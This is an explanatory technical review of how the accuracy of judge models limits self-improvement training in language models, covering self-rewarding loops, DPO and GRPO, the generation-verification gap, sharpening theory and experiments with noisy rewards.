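# How the capability of the judge model limits self-improvement in language models

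## What the judge does in a self-improvement loop

In self-improvement, large language models are trained on material that models themselves produce and evaluate. A model writes several responses to a prompt, a judge decides which are good, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to produce more responses like the good ones, after which the cycle repeats. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a loop that runs without continuing human annotation or correction and in which each round builds on the results of the one before. It also includes loops in which a separate model does the teaching or checking, as long as the whole process runs automatically.

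The student is the model in training, called the policy in reinforcement learning papers. The judge produces the verdicts or comments that the student trains on, and it is often the student itself under a different prompt. The training algorithm's only information about which responses are good comes from the judge, so the student learns the judge's errors along with its correct verdicts. It seems to follow that a weak judge must hold a student back, but it is less obvious how and by how much, and the experimental results look contradictory until one separates several different claims.

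### Origin and a typical round

The best-known early version comes from Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. The standard method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model (a model that outputs a score) to those comparisons, and the language model then trains to score highly. Yuan and colleagues saw two bottlenecks. Human comparisons may limit the training signal to the level of human performance, which matters if the aim is a system that exceeds people. Developers also freeze the reward model before the main training starts, so it cannot improve while the language model does. They proposed having one model both write responses and judge them. Judging a response is a form of instruction following, so a model that gets better at following instructions might also become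 a better judge.

The student model started as Llama 2 70B, an openly available model from Meta, and was first trained on 3,200 human-written examples of instructions with responses and 1,630 examples of how to judge. In each round, a fixed model wrote new prompts, and the student sampled four responses to each. The same student, now prompted as a judge, scored every response from 0 to 5 using a rubric, a written list of criteria covering relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Because its scores varied between attempts, it scored each response three times, and the scores were averaged. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt formed a pair, which was discarded if their scores were equal. Training on 3,964 such pairs produced the next model, which generated and judged the responses for the next round's 6,942 pairs.

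Over two rounds, the student's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.94% to 20.44%. Its own judging also improved, with agreement with human rankings rising from 78.7% of pairs to 80.4% and then 81.7%. This gain was real but small. The initial judging examples, which the researchers had filtered by human rankings, had raised agreement far more, from 65.1% to 78.7%. The gains were also uneven across tasks. On a ten-point test of conversation, scores for mathematics, code and reasoning rose only from 3.83 to 4.17, and accuracy on a set of school-level word problems fell from 60.27% to 57.70%. Yuan and colleagues attribute the weak reasoning results to their seed prompts, which contain few reasoning tasks, but the experiment cannot rule out that the judge was poor at telling sound reasoning from unsound. They call the results preliminary and expect the improvement to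 level off in realistic settings.

### Three outputs of a judge

A word problem shows what a judge can contribute. A shop cuts the price of an $80 jacket by 25%, then takes another 10% off the reduced price. The customer pays $54, because the first cut lowers the price to $60 and the second removes $6. Suppose a student samples four responses to this problem. Three add the discounts together, take 35% off $80 and get $52, with a fluent explanation. The fourth gives $54 in a single line. The table shows how a capable judge and a poor one might assess these responses.

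| Output | Capable judge | Poor judge |
|---|---|---|
| Preference judgment: which response is better | The single line with $54 | A response with $52, which is longer and shows its steps |
| Saturation judgment: whether useful room for improvement remains | Room remains, since three of the four responses are wrong | No room remains, since all four are clear and on topic |
| Corrective feedback: what is wrong and how to fix it | The second discount applies to $60, not $80, so take off $6 and answer $54 | Good working; write the dollar sign on every line |

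These outputs fail in different ways. The mistaken preference teaches the student to add percentages. The mistaken saturation judgment ends practice on a problem that the student mostly gets wrong, and the comment about dollar signs doesn't help the student fix the error. The outputs also require different abilities from the judge. To prefer the right response, a judge needs only some reason to rank $54 above $52. To declare a problem finished, it needs a standard outside the four responses, because even the best of them may be bad. To write the correction, it has to find the faulty step and know what should replace it. A judge that is adequate for one of these jobs may therefore be useless for another.

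Preference judgments usually come from prompting a model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces a well-known prompt in which the judge sees two responses and must give a brief explanation, then a verdict of A, B or a tie, without favouring a response for its position or length. The scores out of five in the self-rewarding experiment provide preferences indirectly, since they imply a ranking.

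Corrective feedback has also been used without training. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of language models as evaluators, describes systems such as Self-Refine, in which a model comments on its own response and revises it. In a self-improvement loop, the revised response can become training data, and a bad correction then does lasting damage. Saturation judgments get less attention, partly because many loops make them without a separate step. When Yuan and colleagues discarded tied responses, they in effect treated a tie as a sign that the model had nothing to learn from the prompt.

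### From verdict to update

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, one of two algorithms that recur in this literature. Each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. DPO raises the probability that the student produces the preferred response and lowers the probability of the rejected one, both relative to a frozen reference model, typically the student before training. It needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It uses only the order of the two responses, so it doesn't distinguish a slight preference from a strong one.

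*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) shows from the gradient of the DPO loss that a pair carries more weight the more strongly the student favours the response the judge rejected. This concentrates training on the student's mistakes when the judge is good, but when the judge is poor, the algorithm can also give extra weight to pairs the student ranked correctly, such as one where the student already leans towards the correct answer of $54 and the judge prefers $52.

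Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, works on scores. Older methods of reinforcement learning train a second model, the critic, to predict how well a response should do; *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, replaced the critic with the average of a group of responses to the same prompt. The algorithm gives each response an advantage:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

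A positive advantage makes a response more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. If a judge gives the correct $54 response a score of 1 and the other three 0, the correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others get about −0.58 each. If a more lenient judge also accepts one of the $52 responses, both accepted responses get +1 and the other two get −1. If the judge accepts only one wrong response, that response gets +1.73, and the correct one gets −0.58 and becomes less likely, along with the other two.

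If the judge accepts all four responses, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the problem. The same happens whenever the scores are uniform, whether the responses are all excellent, all bad, or different in ways the judge cannot detect. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, note that groups with uniform scores are common even when the checker is correct, and that one variant of GRPO filters them out.

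### Measuring a judge's errors

Two rates describe the errors of a judge that accepts or rejects responses. The true positive rate is the share of good responses it accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of bad responses it accepts. Youden's index, J, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that does no better than chance has a J of 0. A negative J means the judge is more likely to accept a bad response than a good one.

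Accuracy can be a misleading measure of how useful a judge is for training. Suppose 20 of 100 responses are right. A judge that rejects all 100 is 80% accurate, but its J (true positive rate minus false positive rate) is 0 and the model learns nothing from it. A judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% is only 74% accurate, and it accepts 18 right responses and 24 wrong ones, so most of what it rewards is wrong. But its J is 0.6, and a right response is three times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one. If the judge's errors are random within each class, the average update still favours right responses.

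Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on a standard set of 500 competition mathematics problems that give an idea of realistic values for J. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no incorrect ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model judge rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones, for a J of about 0.50. These figures describe a judge on a particular set of responses and can change when the student that writes them changes.

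### Kinds of judge

A fixed external judge, such as a frozen reward model or a separate language model with a judging prompt, neither gains nor loses ability during training. Eventually, a student that keeps improving may produce responses that the judge cannot rank.

When a model judges itself, each round of training also changes how it judges, as a side effect. The student and judge may also miss the same errors. For example, a model that adds successive discounts together when solving the jacket problem will probably mark $52 as correct. Yang and colleagues also report that language models tend to favour their own outputs and that self-rewarding loops amplify this tendency.

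Unlike a self-judge, a judge trained alongside the student gets its own training data. Wang and colleagues describe how Anthropic retrained both the preference models and the student roughly every week on fresh human feedback. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) mentions one hybrid loop, in which a model also evaluates its own judgments.

A mechanical check involves no judgment in the ordinary sense. A program compares the final answer with a key, or runs the student's code against unit tests, which are small programs that try the code on chosen inputs. A checker that compares text may still reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2", and Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. Unit tests more often err by accepting wrong code, because they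 cannot cover every case. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training on such incomplete tests and describes them as too accepting but still able to separate right from wrong on average. The share of output that was wrong code passing the tests did not grow in any of the three model families it covered. Coverage limits a mechanical check, so a more capable model in the loop does not fix it unless that model writes better tests.

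### Where the bottleneck lies now

Yuan and colleagues identified human data and frozen reward models as the bottleneck. In a survey two years later, Yang and colleagues find that replacing people with models has largely moved the bottleneck to the models instead of removing it. Human supervision is expensive and fallible, but language models that serve as judges contradict themselves, sometimes giving one preference when they rate responses and another when they rank them. They also struggle to supervise tasks they could not do themselves. Weaker models produce noisier signals and gain less from the loop. Yang and colleagues suggest that self-improvement is not worthwhile below some threshold of capability. Their evidence is that small models often fail to correct themselves, and learn better from a stronger model's outputs than from their own reinforcement learning, but this does not isolate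 poor judging from the other weaknesses of small models.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) gives evidence that a self-improvement loop can stall for reasons other than inaccurate verdicts. In its experiments on three algorithmic tasks, a model made training labels for harder problems by combining its own predictions on their parts. Weaker starting models gained less. Filtering out bad labels restored progress but could leave parts of the task with no labels, and more accurate labels alone were not enough to sustain improvement.

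### Three versions of the limit

The claim that a weak judge limits its student can mean three things. The student may learn more slowly but reach the same level, in which case more computation can make up for the weak judge. It may settle at a lower level than it would have reached with a better judge, in which case only a better judge or a different signal will help. Or it may get worse as training continues.

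In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) ask whether noise in the judge's verdicts changes how fast the student learns or where it ends up. In their mathematical model of GRPO, the outcome depends on the sign of J. If J is positive, the student approaches the same final accuracy as with a perfect judge, but more slowly. If J is zero, it drifts, and if J is negative, wrong responses take over. Their Python programming experiments with artificial errors reproduced the change of direction at zero. The result assumes that errors occur at random among the good responses and among the bad ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the wider literature that random errors mostly slow learning, but also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or when a penalty keeps the student close to its starting point. Bad responses that the judge reliably accepts are more dangerous if the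 student can learn to produce them, and can stop learning or make performance collapse.

A judge's errors could slow learning, lower the level the model finally reaches, or push training in the wrong direction, and each claim needs its own evidence. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO and deliberately corrupted the verdicts. The average score over six benchmarks was 48.4 with clean verdicts, 47.8 when the checker wrongly rejected 10% of correct responses, and 46.8 when it wrongly accepted 10% of incorrect ones, so false acceptances did more harm. Scores at the end of training don't show whether a longer run would have closed the gap, so the errors may have slowed learning or lowered the final level. Distinguishing the two requires learning curves that run until they flatten. Showing that training went in the wrong direction requires a student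 that ends up worse than it started according to a gold judge, meaning ground truth or a stronger judge that took no part in the training.

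## How much improvement a judge's selection can supply

When a judge only accepts, rejects or ranks responses, it adds no text of its own to the training data. The student improves because good responses that it already writes some of the time become more common. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect of selection with the generation–verification gap, which is the average quality of a model's responses after a judge has filtered or reweighted them, minus the average quality before.

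### The gap defined

Let f(y | x) be the probability that a student f gives response y to prompt x. A judge g scores the response, and a function w turns the score into a weight of zero or more. The reweighted distribution is

f_w(y | x) = f(y | x) × w(x, y) ÷ Z(x)

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities for each prompt so that they add up to 1. If Q is average quality over prompts and responses, then

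gap(f, g) = Q(f_w) − Q(f)

The training method determines w. Rejection sampling trains the student only on responses that the judge scores at or above a threshold, so w is 1 for those responses and 0 for the rest. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, w is e^(score/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. This makes high-scoring responses more likely without reducing any response's probability to zero.

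A positive gap leads to improvement only under three conditions. The student's responses to a prompt must vary in quality, because reweighting equally good responses doesn't change their average quality. The judge's scores must reflect differences in quality among this student's responses. The student must also learn the reweighted distribution. If its average quality after training is within ε of that distribution's, it improves by at least the gap minus ε.

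Song and colleagues prefer this measure to comparing accuracy before and after training, because training also changes things unrelated to judging. In their runs, two models gained more in the first round than the gap could account for. The extra gain came from learning to put the final answer in the required format.

### What two judges leave in the training set

Suppose a student gets each problem in a set right 40% of the time. A judge that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones passes 32 right and 18 wrong answers out of every 100. The training set is then 64% right, and the gap between that and the student's 40% is 24 percentage points. A weaker judge that accepts 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones passes 24 right and 30 wrong, so its training set is 44% right and the gap is about 4 points.

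With p for the student's accuracy, T for the judge's true positive rate and F for its false positive rate, the general formula is

gap = p(1 − p)(T − F) ÷ (pT + (1 − p)F)

The term T − F is Youden's index, so the gap is positive exactly when the judge does better than chance, but the index alone doesn't determine the gap's size. A strict judge that accepts half of the right answers and no wrong ones has the same index as the first judge, 0.5, yet its training set contains only right answers. Losing the other half of the right answers is acceptable if sampling takes little compute.

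The gain from a second round depends on the kind of error the judge makes. Suppose the student has learned the first judge's 64% mixture exactly. If the judge's errors are random and their rates stay the same, the next training set is 83% right. Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by T/F, so the weaker judge can also bring the student past 64%, but it needs six rounds. Rad and colleagues derived this pattern for random errors, where a weak judge slows learning but doesn't lower its end point.

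Now suppose the errors are systematic, and the judge always gives the same response the same verdict. The first filter removes everything the judge rejects. The student then writes only responses that pass, so the second filter removes nothing and accuracy stays at 64% with the first judge or 44% with the second. In this case the weak judge lowers the final accuracy, and more rounds do not help.

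### Measurements by model size

Song and colleagues sampled 128 responses per problem and had the judge assess each one once. They used models without instruction tuning, to keep its effects out of the results. In one method, the judge's score was the probability it gave to the word "Correct" over "Incorrect". In others, it wrote a short justification and then a score out of ten or a yes-or-no verdict. The table shows results for the Qwen-1.5 family of models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with each model judging its own responses. The relative gap is the gap on each problem divided by the room left for improvement, averaged over problems. It is included because a model that is 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point.

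| Parameters | Accuracy before filtering (%) | Gap, score out of ten (points) | Relative gap, score out of ten (%) | Gap, probability of "Correct" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.31 | −0.01 | −0.13 | −1.42 |
| 1.8 billion | 32.81 | 0.95 | 3.10 | 2.70 |
| 4 billion | 50.21 | 2.14 | 6.92 | 4.63 |
| 7 billion | 53.17 | 1.84 | 5.50 | 7.42 |
| 14 billion | 63.87 | 1.69 | 8.00 | −5.61 |
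| 32 billion | 70.25 | 1.84 | 8.40 | −1.98 |
| 72 billion | 74.55 | 2.47 | 14.96 | 4.75 |

With written scores, selection adds less than 2.5 points at any model size. The relative gap rises with size, apart from a dip at 7 billion parameters. Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows with the logarithm of pre-training compute. The trend is less certain for instruction-tuned models, which are the ones people use, because two of the three families they tested did not show it.

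The last column shows that a large model can still be a harmful judge if it uses the wrong method. Filtering by the probability of "Correct" lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score by 5.61 points. Methods can also complement each other. For the largest Qwen-2 model, three methods gave gaps of 2.08 to 2.51 points when used separately, and 3.65 points when a response had to pass all three.

Song and colleagues conclude that the smallest models cannot improve themselves, but their figures support this more clearly for written judgments than for judgment in general. The smallest Qwen-2 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, gained less than one point from written judgments but 3.39 points from the probability it assigned to "Correct", using the same threshold rule as in the table.

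When a model judges itself, changing the model changes both the student and the judge. To separate their effects, one study paired different models from the Qwen-2 and Llama-2 families as student and judge. The improvement from the judge's selection grew with the size of the judge when the student was held fixed, and shrank as the student became more capable when the judge was held fixed. It shrank because a stronger student's errors are harder to detect.

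### Tasks and rounds where the gap vanishes

Selection barely changed accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41.45% of them correctly, and filtering changed this by less than a third of a percentage point. Across all the model families tested, no model gained a full point, and one lost 2.3 points. Song and colleagues suggest that a model needs the same stored fact to answer a question and to check the answer, so checking adds little information.

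Sudoku differs in that a finished grid is much easier to check than to fill in, yet selection did not help every model. On 288 four-by-four puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.82%, and selecting among its responses added 17 points. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 gained nothing. After seeing these results, the researchers suggested that even an easy check takes some reasoning, and that the models had probably seen many checked mathematics solutions in pre-training but few checked Sudoku grids.

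On GSM8K, the gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar pace in models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this took four rounds. When the 7-billion-parameter model judged answers by the probability it assigned to "Correct", the gap almost disappeared after one round. If the judge had made random errors at constant rates, the gap would have closed more slowly, because a few points of extra accuracy barely change the gap that the formula predicts. The rapid closing is consistent with a judge that keeps accepting the same wrong answers.

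### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, ask how a model can improve from its own judgments when these add no new information. They propose that a model may contain good responses it rarely produces. Finding the most likely complete response to a prompt is intractable in the worst case, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, but computing the probability of a given response is easy. Training can shift the model towards responses it already rates highly, which they call sharpening.

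Their theorems use a very simple judge, which scores a response by the logarithm of the probability the original model gives it. A fully sharpened model gives the original model's most likely response nearly every time, on nearly every prompt. The cost of getting there depends on coverage:

C = average over prompts of 1 ÷ p*(x)

p*(x) is the probability that the original model gives its most likely response to prompt x. If p* is 1 in 50 on every prompt, C is 50. C is an average over prompts, and difficult prompts dominate it. If p* is 1 in 2 on half of the prompts and 1 in 1,000 on the rest, C is 501.

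Huang and colleagues prove that, for some classes of models, any method that can only sample responses and read their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C/ε², where ε is the share of prompts on which it may fail. Rejection sampling comes close to this bound if the student can represent the filtered distribution. A variant that adapts the number of samples to each prompt improves the dependence on ε. Reinforcement learning that explores unfamiliar responses can avoid the dependence on C, but the proof assumes that the model class has a helpful structure and that the best response is clearly more probable than the next. They work out this result for a simple linear model. Their training experiments used only filtering.

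The theorem limits how efficiently a model can be sharpened, but the quality of the result depends on whether likely responses are good. If a model's most likely answer to the $54 jacket problem is $52, it will answer $52 every time after perfect sharpening. In the experiments, choosing the most likely of 50 samples beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task. Results were mixed in comparison with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next word or word fragment. Some models did worse as the number of samples grew, either because their probabilities were a poor guide to quality or because the rule favoured short responses with too little reasoning. Training on the selected responses raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by about 19% relative to greedy decoding on MATH but by less than 2% on GSM8K.

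### The solver–verifier model

Where sharpening theory counts samples, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe a whole training run and derive the level at which it stops. They track two uncertainties. The solver's uncertainty, U_s, is the average negative log-probability of the responses the student gives. The verifier's uncertainty, U_v, is the same quantity for the responses the student selects from several samples of its own. Lower values count as greater capability. Over training time t,

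dU_s/dt = −αE and dU_v/dt = −βE, with E ≈ k(U_s − U_v) − b

The driving force E depends on the gap between the two uncertainties, and α, β, k and b are constants fitted to each run. Because the model assumes that the solver improves faster than the verifier (α greater than β), the gap narrows and progress slows exponentially. It stops when the gap reaches b/k, which need not be zero. The equations then give the solver's total improvement as

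α ÷ (α − β) × (initial gap − final gap)

If the verifier never improves (β = 0), the student gains the amount by which the gap closes. If the verifier improves half as fast as the solver, the student gains twice that amount. A smaller initial gap means a smaller total gain, so in this account a weak judge lowers the student's final level.

Sun and colleagues assume these equations instead of deriving them from how neural networks learn, and they treat the driving force as linear in the gap. For Phi-4-mini, another small Microsoft model, exponential curves explained over 90% of the variation in uncertainty over ten epochs of training. But such curves would fit many processes that level off, so the fit is weak evidence for the proposed cause. Uncertainty is also an imperfect measure of capability, since a model can be confidently wrong. The selection rule also favours a positive gap by construction,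 because it picks the response with the least uncertainty per word fragment among those the judge accepts.

Accuracy rose along with confidence. Phi-4-mini improved from 30.31% to 45.08% on MATH and from 73.42% to 88.53% on GSM8K. These accuracies were measured on the training problems, so they don't show how much the model improved on new ones.

### Why facts differ from mathematics

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that models can recognise a fact before they can recall it, although the near-zero gaps on Natural Questions suggest otherwise. They fine-tuned eight models from four families on sentences stating invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested recall and recognition throughout training. Recognition came first in every family. With more training, recall usually caught up and the gap closed. A factual gap therefore appears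 when a model has seen a fact often enough to recognise it but too rarely to recall it.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in large commercial models, using events with more or less coverage online. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. As a judge, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of false ones. According to the filtering formula, these rates would produce a training set that is 87% correct, which seems hard to reconcile with the results on Natural Questions.

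The two results are compatible, because the researchers supplied the false scores themselves. In self-improvement, the judge has to reject the model's own wrong answers, which the model finds plausible, and it may accept far more than 12% of those. The two studies also used different models and ways of judging. Davidson and colleagues' figures show that models can recognise facts they fail to recall, but not how much a self-improvement loop would gain from this, because they did not test selection among a model's own responses.

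Raising the reasoning effort of the commercial models also left both recall and overall accuracy at verification roughly unchanged. A judge can check the $54 in the jacket problem by working through the two discounts, but it cannot calculate the score of a basketball game. The models fine-tuned on a changed fact gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the old and the new answer as correct. A judge that does this cannot filter out the old answer if the student gives it.

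### Answers the student never samples

Early in their training on the invented facts, some models could verify a fact well above chance while almost never producing it. A judge with this ability would recognise the right answer, but selection cannot use the ability if the student never produces that answer. Reweighting multiplies each response's probability by a weight, so a probability of zero stays at zero. Even a perfect judge can only reject every response to such a problem, which leaves nothing to train on.

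In practice, the number of samples sets the limit. If each sample has a probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of N samples is right is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The highest accuracy a perfect judge can reach by selection is the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples. If each sample has a 1% chance of being right, four samples include a right answer 4% of the time, and 128 samples do so 72% of the time. If the chance is 0.01%, even 128 samples include a right answer only about 1% of the time.

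Average accuracy doesn't show this limit. Suppose the student that is right 40% of the time always solves the same 40% of problems and always fails the rest. The first judge in the filtering example still leaves a training set that is 64% right, but only by dropping failed problems. Each remaining problem appears only with answers the student would have given anyway. The gap is zero because reweighting happens within each prompt, where the answers are either all right or all wrong.

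Huang and colleagues found that, for most pairings of model and task, 50 samples contained a correct answer to most prompts. This may overstate how much a good judge could improve the student, because several of the tasks were true-or-false or multiple-choice, where 50 guesses will usually include the correct option by luck. Selecting those lucky responses may not teach the student sound reasoning.

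An imperfect judge can also reduce how much selection improves the model in later rounds. As Song and colleagues ran more rounds of self-improvement, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model became more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts but less likely to solve it in many. The model was losing rare correct answers as it settled on wrong ones that the judge accepted. This also happened when a 72-billion-parameter model judged the responses, but not when the researchers filtered them using the true answers.

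The limit applies to selection on a given problem in a given round. Training on some problems could still teach a student to solve others, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, although they saw no sign of this in their experiments. Answers can also come from outside the loop. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the selected responses with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. On MATH, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.47%, this raised final accuracy by 1.16 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.35 for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with self-improvement alone. On GSM8K, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 91.18% and both students reached nearly 89% on their own, its answers raised Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 0.10 points and lowered Llama's by 0.77.

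## How errors in preference judgments affect training

A judge that sometimes prefers the worse response puts wrong examples into the student's training data. When these errors are random, the correct verdicts outnumber them and the student mainly needs more data. When the judge makes the same error on every response of a certain kind, any additional data it labels will contain that error too.

### Random flips

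Suppose a judge compares two responses and picks the worse one with probability e, whatever the responses contain. If a verdict for the better response counts as +1 and a verdict for the worse one as −1, a perfect judge's verdicts average +1 and this judge's average (1 − e) − e, or 1 − 2e. The average training signal shrinks by that factor, but each verdict still changes the student by as much as before, so individual updates vary about as much. The error in an average of n verdicts is proportional to 1/√n, so matching the perfect judge's precision relative to the size of the signal takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons.

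| Error rate e | Signal left (1 − 2e) | Comparisons needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 1.6 times as many |
| 0.20 | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 0.30 | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
| 0.40 | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 100 times |

Training needs slightly more comparisons when the judge makes a few errors, and far more as its error rate approaches 50%. Lowering the error rate from 45% to 40% reduces the number of comparisons needed by three quarters. At 50%, no number of comparisons is enough, and above 50%, more comparisons make the student model worse.

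In DPO, random flips in the judge's verdicts weaken the learned preference without reversing it, at least with unlimited data. Suppose response A should beat response B in 90% of comparisons, but the judge flips 20% of verdicts. A then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of comparisons. DPO fits log-odds of about 1.0 instead of 2.2, so the trained model still prefers A, but less strongly. Real datasets often contain only one verdict per pair, in which case only verdicts on similar pairs can offset a flipped one.

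*CompassDPO* (2026) randomly flipped 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in a public set of safety preferences and tested the students on clean labels. Every method got worse as flips increased, and plain DPO was highly sensitive to them. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) likewise reports that the quality of DPO falls steadily as the share of flipped labels rises. Because the number of pairs stayed fixed, neither result shows whether flipped labels slow learning or lower the final level students can reach.

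### The drift of bad responses under GRPO

For reinforcement learning, a derivation by Rad and colleagues does separate them. It tracks the probability p that a student gives a bad response to one prompt. The judge accepts good responses at rate T and bad ones at rate F, and J is defined as T − F. If the judge errs at the same rate e in both directions, J = 1 − 2e, which is the same factor as for random flips.

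1. Training adjusts the log-odds of a bad response, z = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Each sampled response moves z by its advantage times a gradient, which is 1 − p for a bad response and −p for a good one.
2. Bad responses occur with probability p and good ones with probability 1 − p. The average push on z is therefore p(1 − p) × (average advantage of bad responses − average advantage of good ones).
3. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. With learning rate η, the share of bad responses changes at the rate −η × [p(1 − p)]² × (advantage of good − advantage of bad).
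4. The judge's average score is q = (1 − p)T + pF, with standard deviation σ = √(q(1 − q)). Good responses score T on average and bad ones F, so their average advantages are (T − q) ÷ σ and (F − q) ÷ σ. The difference is J ÷ σ.

Putting these together gives

dp/dt = −η × (J ÷ σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

Every factor after the minus sign except J is positive, so the sign of J alone determines whether the student improves, drifts or gets worse.

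The student improves faster when J, the share of right answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts, is larger relative to σ, the standard deviation of the judge's verdicts (1 for accept, 0 for reject). For a student that is right 40% of the time, J ÷ σ is 2.04 with a perfect judge, 1.00 with a judge that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and 0.20 with a judge that accepts 60% and 50%. The student therefore improves about half as fast with the second judge as with the perfect one, and about a tenth as fast with the third, but it reaches the same end point.

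This is the strongest argument against the idea that a weak judge sets a hard limit on its student's ability. Given sufficient training, a judge only slightly better than chance would be enough. However, a weaker judge increases the number of samples needed more than it slows training. Rad and colleagues note that small groups of responses add random fluctuations to each update, and these do not shrink along with J. Maintaining the same signal-to-noise ratio therefore takes about 1/J² times as many responses, the same factor as for flipped comparisons.

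### The programming experiment

To test the equation, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. They used unit tests to get the true verdicts, then corrupted those verdicts at random. Each run took 1,410 training steps, with eight responses per prompt and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. The table shows average accuracy over five runs on 594 held-out problems. Before training, the model's accuracy on these problems was about 12.8%.

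| J | Wrong responses accepted | Right responses rejected | Accuracy after training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The change of direction at zero occurred as predicted. The prediction that the runs reach the same final level remains unconfirmed, because the runs with J at 0.3 had gained less than half as much as the clean run when training stopped. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that two passes through the data are too few to show where the curves would end.

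The two judges in the table with J at 0.3 gave different results, and false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. The start of training explains this better than the end. At 12.8% accuracy, J ÷ σ is 1.56 for the judge that only makes false rejections and 0.68 for the one that only makes false acceptances, so the equation predicts faster early learning with the first. Rad and colleagues instead relate the difference to how fast errors disappear late in training, but by their formulas, errors should disappear faster at that stage with the judge that makes no false rejections.

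The collapse at J = −0.1 is harder to explain. The equation predicts a slow decline, slower than the gains at 0.3, yet the student lost nearly all its accuracy. Rad and colleagues suspect that failing students wrote longer responses, which hit the length limit and scored zero even when they were on the way to a right answer. That would have lowered the real J further.

### Limited training and penalties for drift

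The rough doubling of training time at J = 0.5 underestimates the delay in the last stretch of training. With a perfect judge, the share of bad responses eventually falls as 1/t², because σ shrinks as the responses become uniformly right, and dividing by a small σ magnifies the remaining differences. If the judge rejects some right responses, σ stays well above zero and the share falls only as 1/t. For a judge that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the late-stage formulas imply about four times as much training as with a perfect judge to reach 1% errors, and nearly thirteen times as much to reach 0.1%. A run with a fixed budget stops long before that, so the delay lowers its final accuracy.

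Many runs also penalise the student for drifting from its starting model. Rad and colleagues show that p then settles where the reward and the penalty balance:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ln(p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)) − c × (J ÷ σ) × p(1 − p)

Here p₀ is the starting model's share of bad responses and c is the strength of the reward relative to the penalty. With c = 4 and a student that starts at 40% accuracy, a perfect judge raises accuracy to 78%. The judge that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones raises it to 63%, and the judge that accepts 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones raises it to 45%. More training does not help, because accuracy stops changing at these levels. So a weak judge can lower final accuracy even when all its errors are random, unless developers weaken the penalty and accept the drift it was meant to prevent.

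The size of the loss in practice depends heavily on the model and the set-up. Gupta and Joshi report experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Those runs had a fixed length and a drift penalty but no clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the student. In a short test, adding clipping recovered about 6 points. Lv and colleagues, also covered in the synthesis, flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which leaves J at 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of questions flipped, although the equation predicts at worst slow learning in that case.

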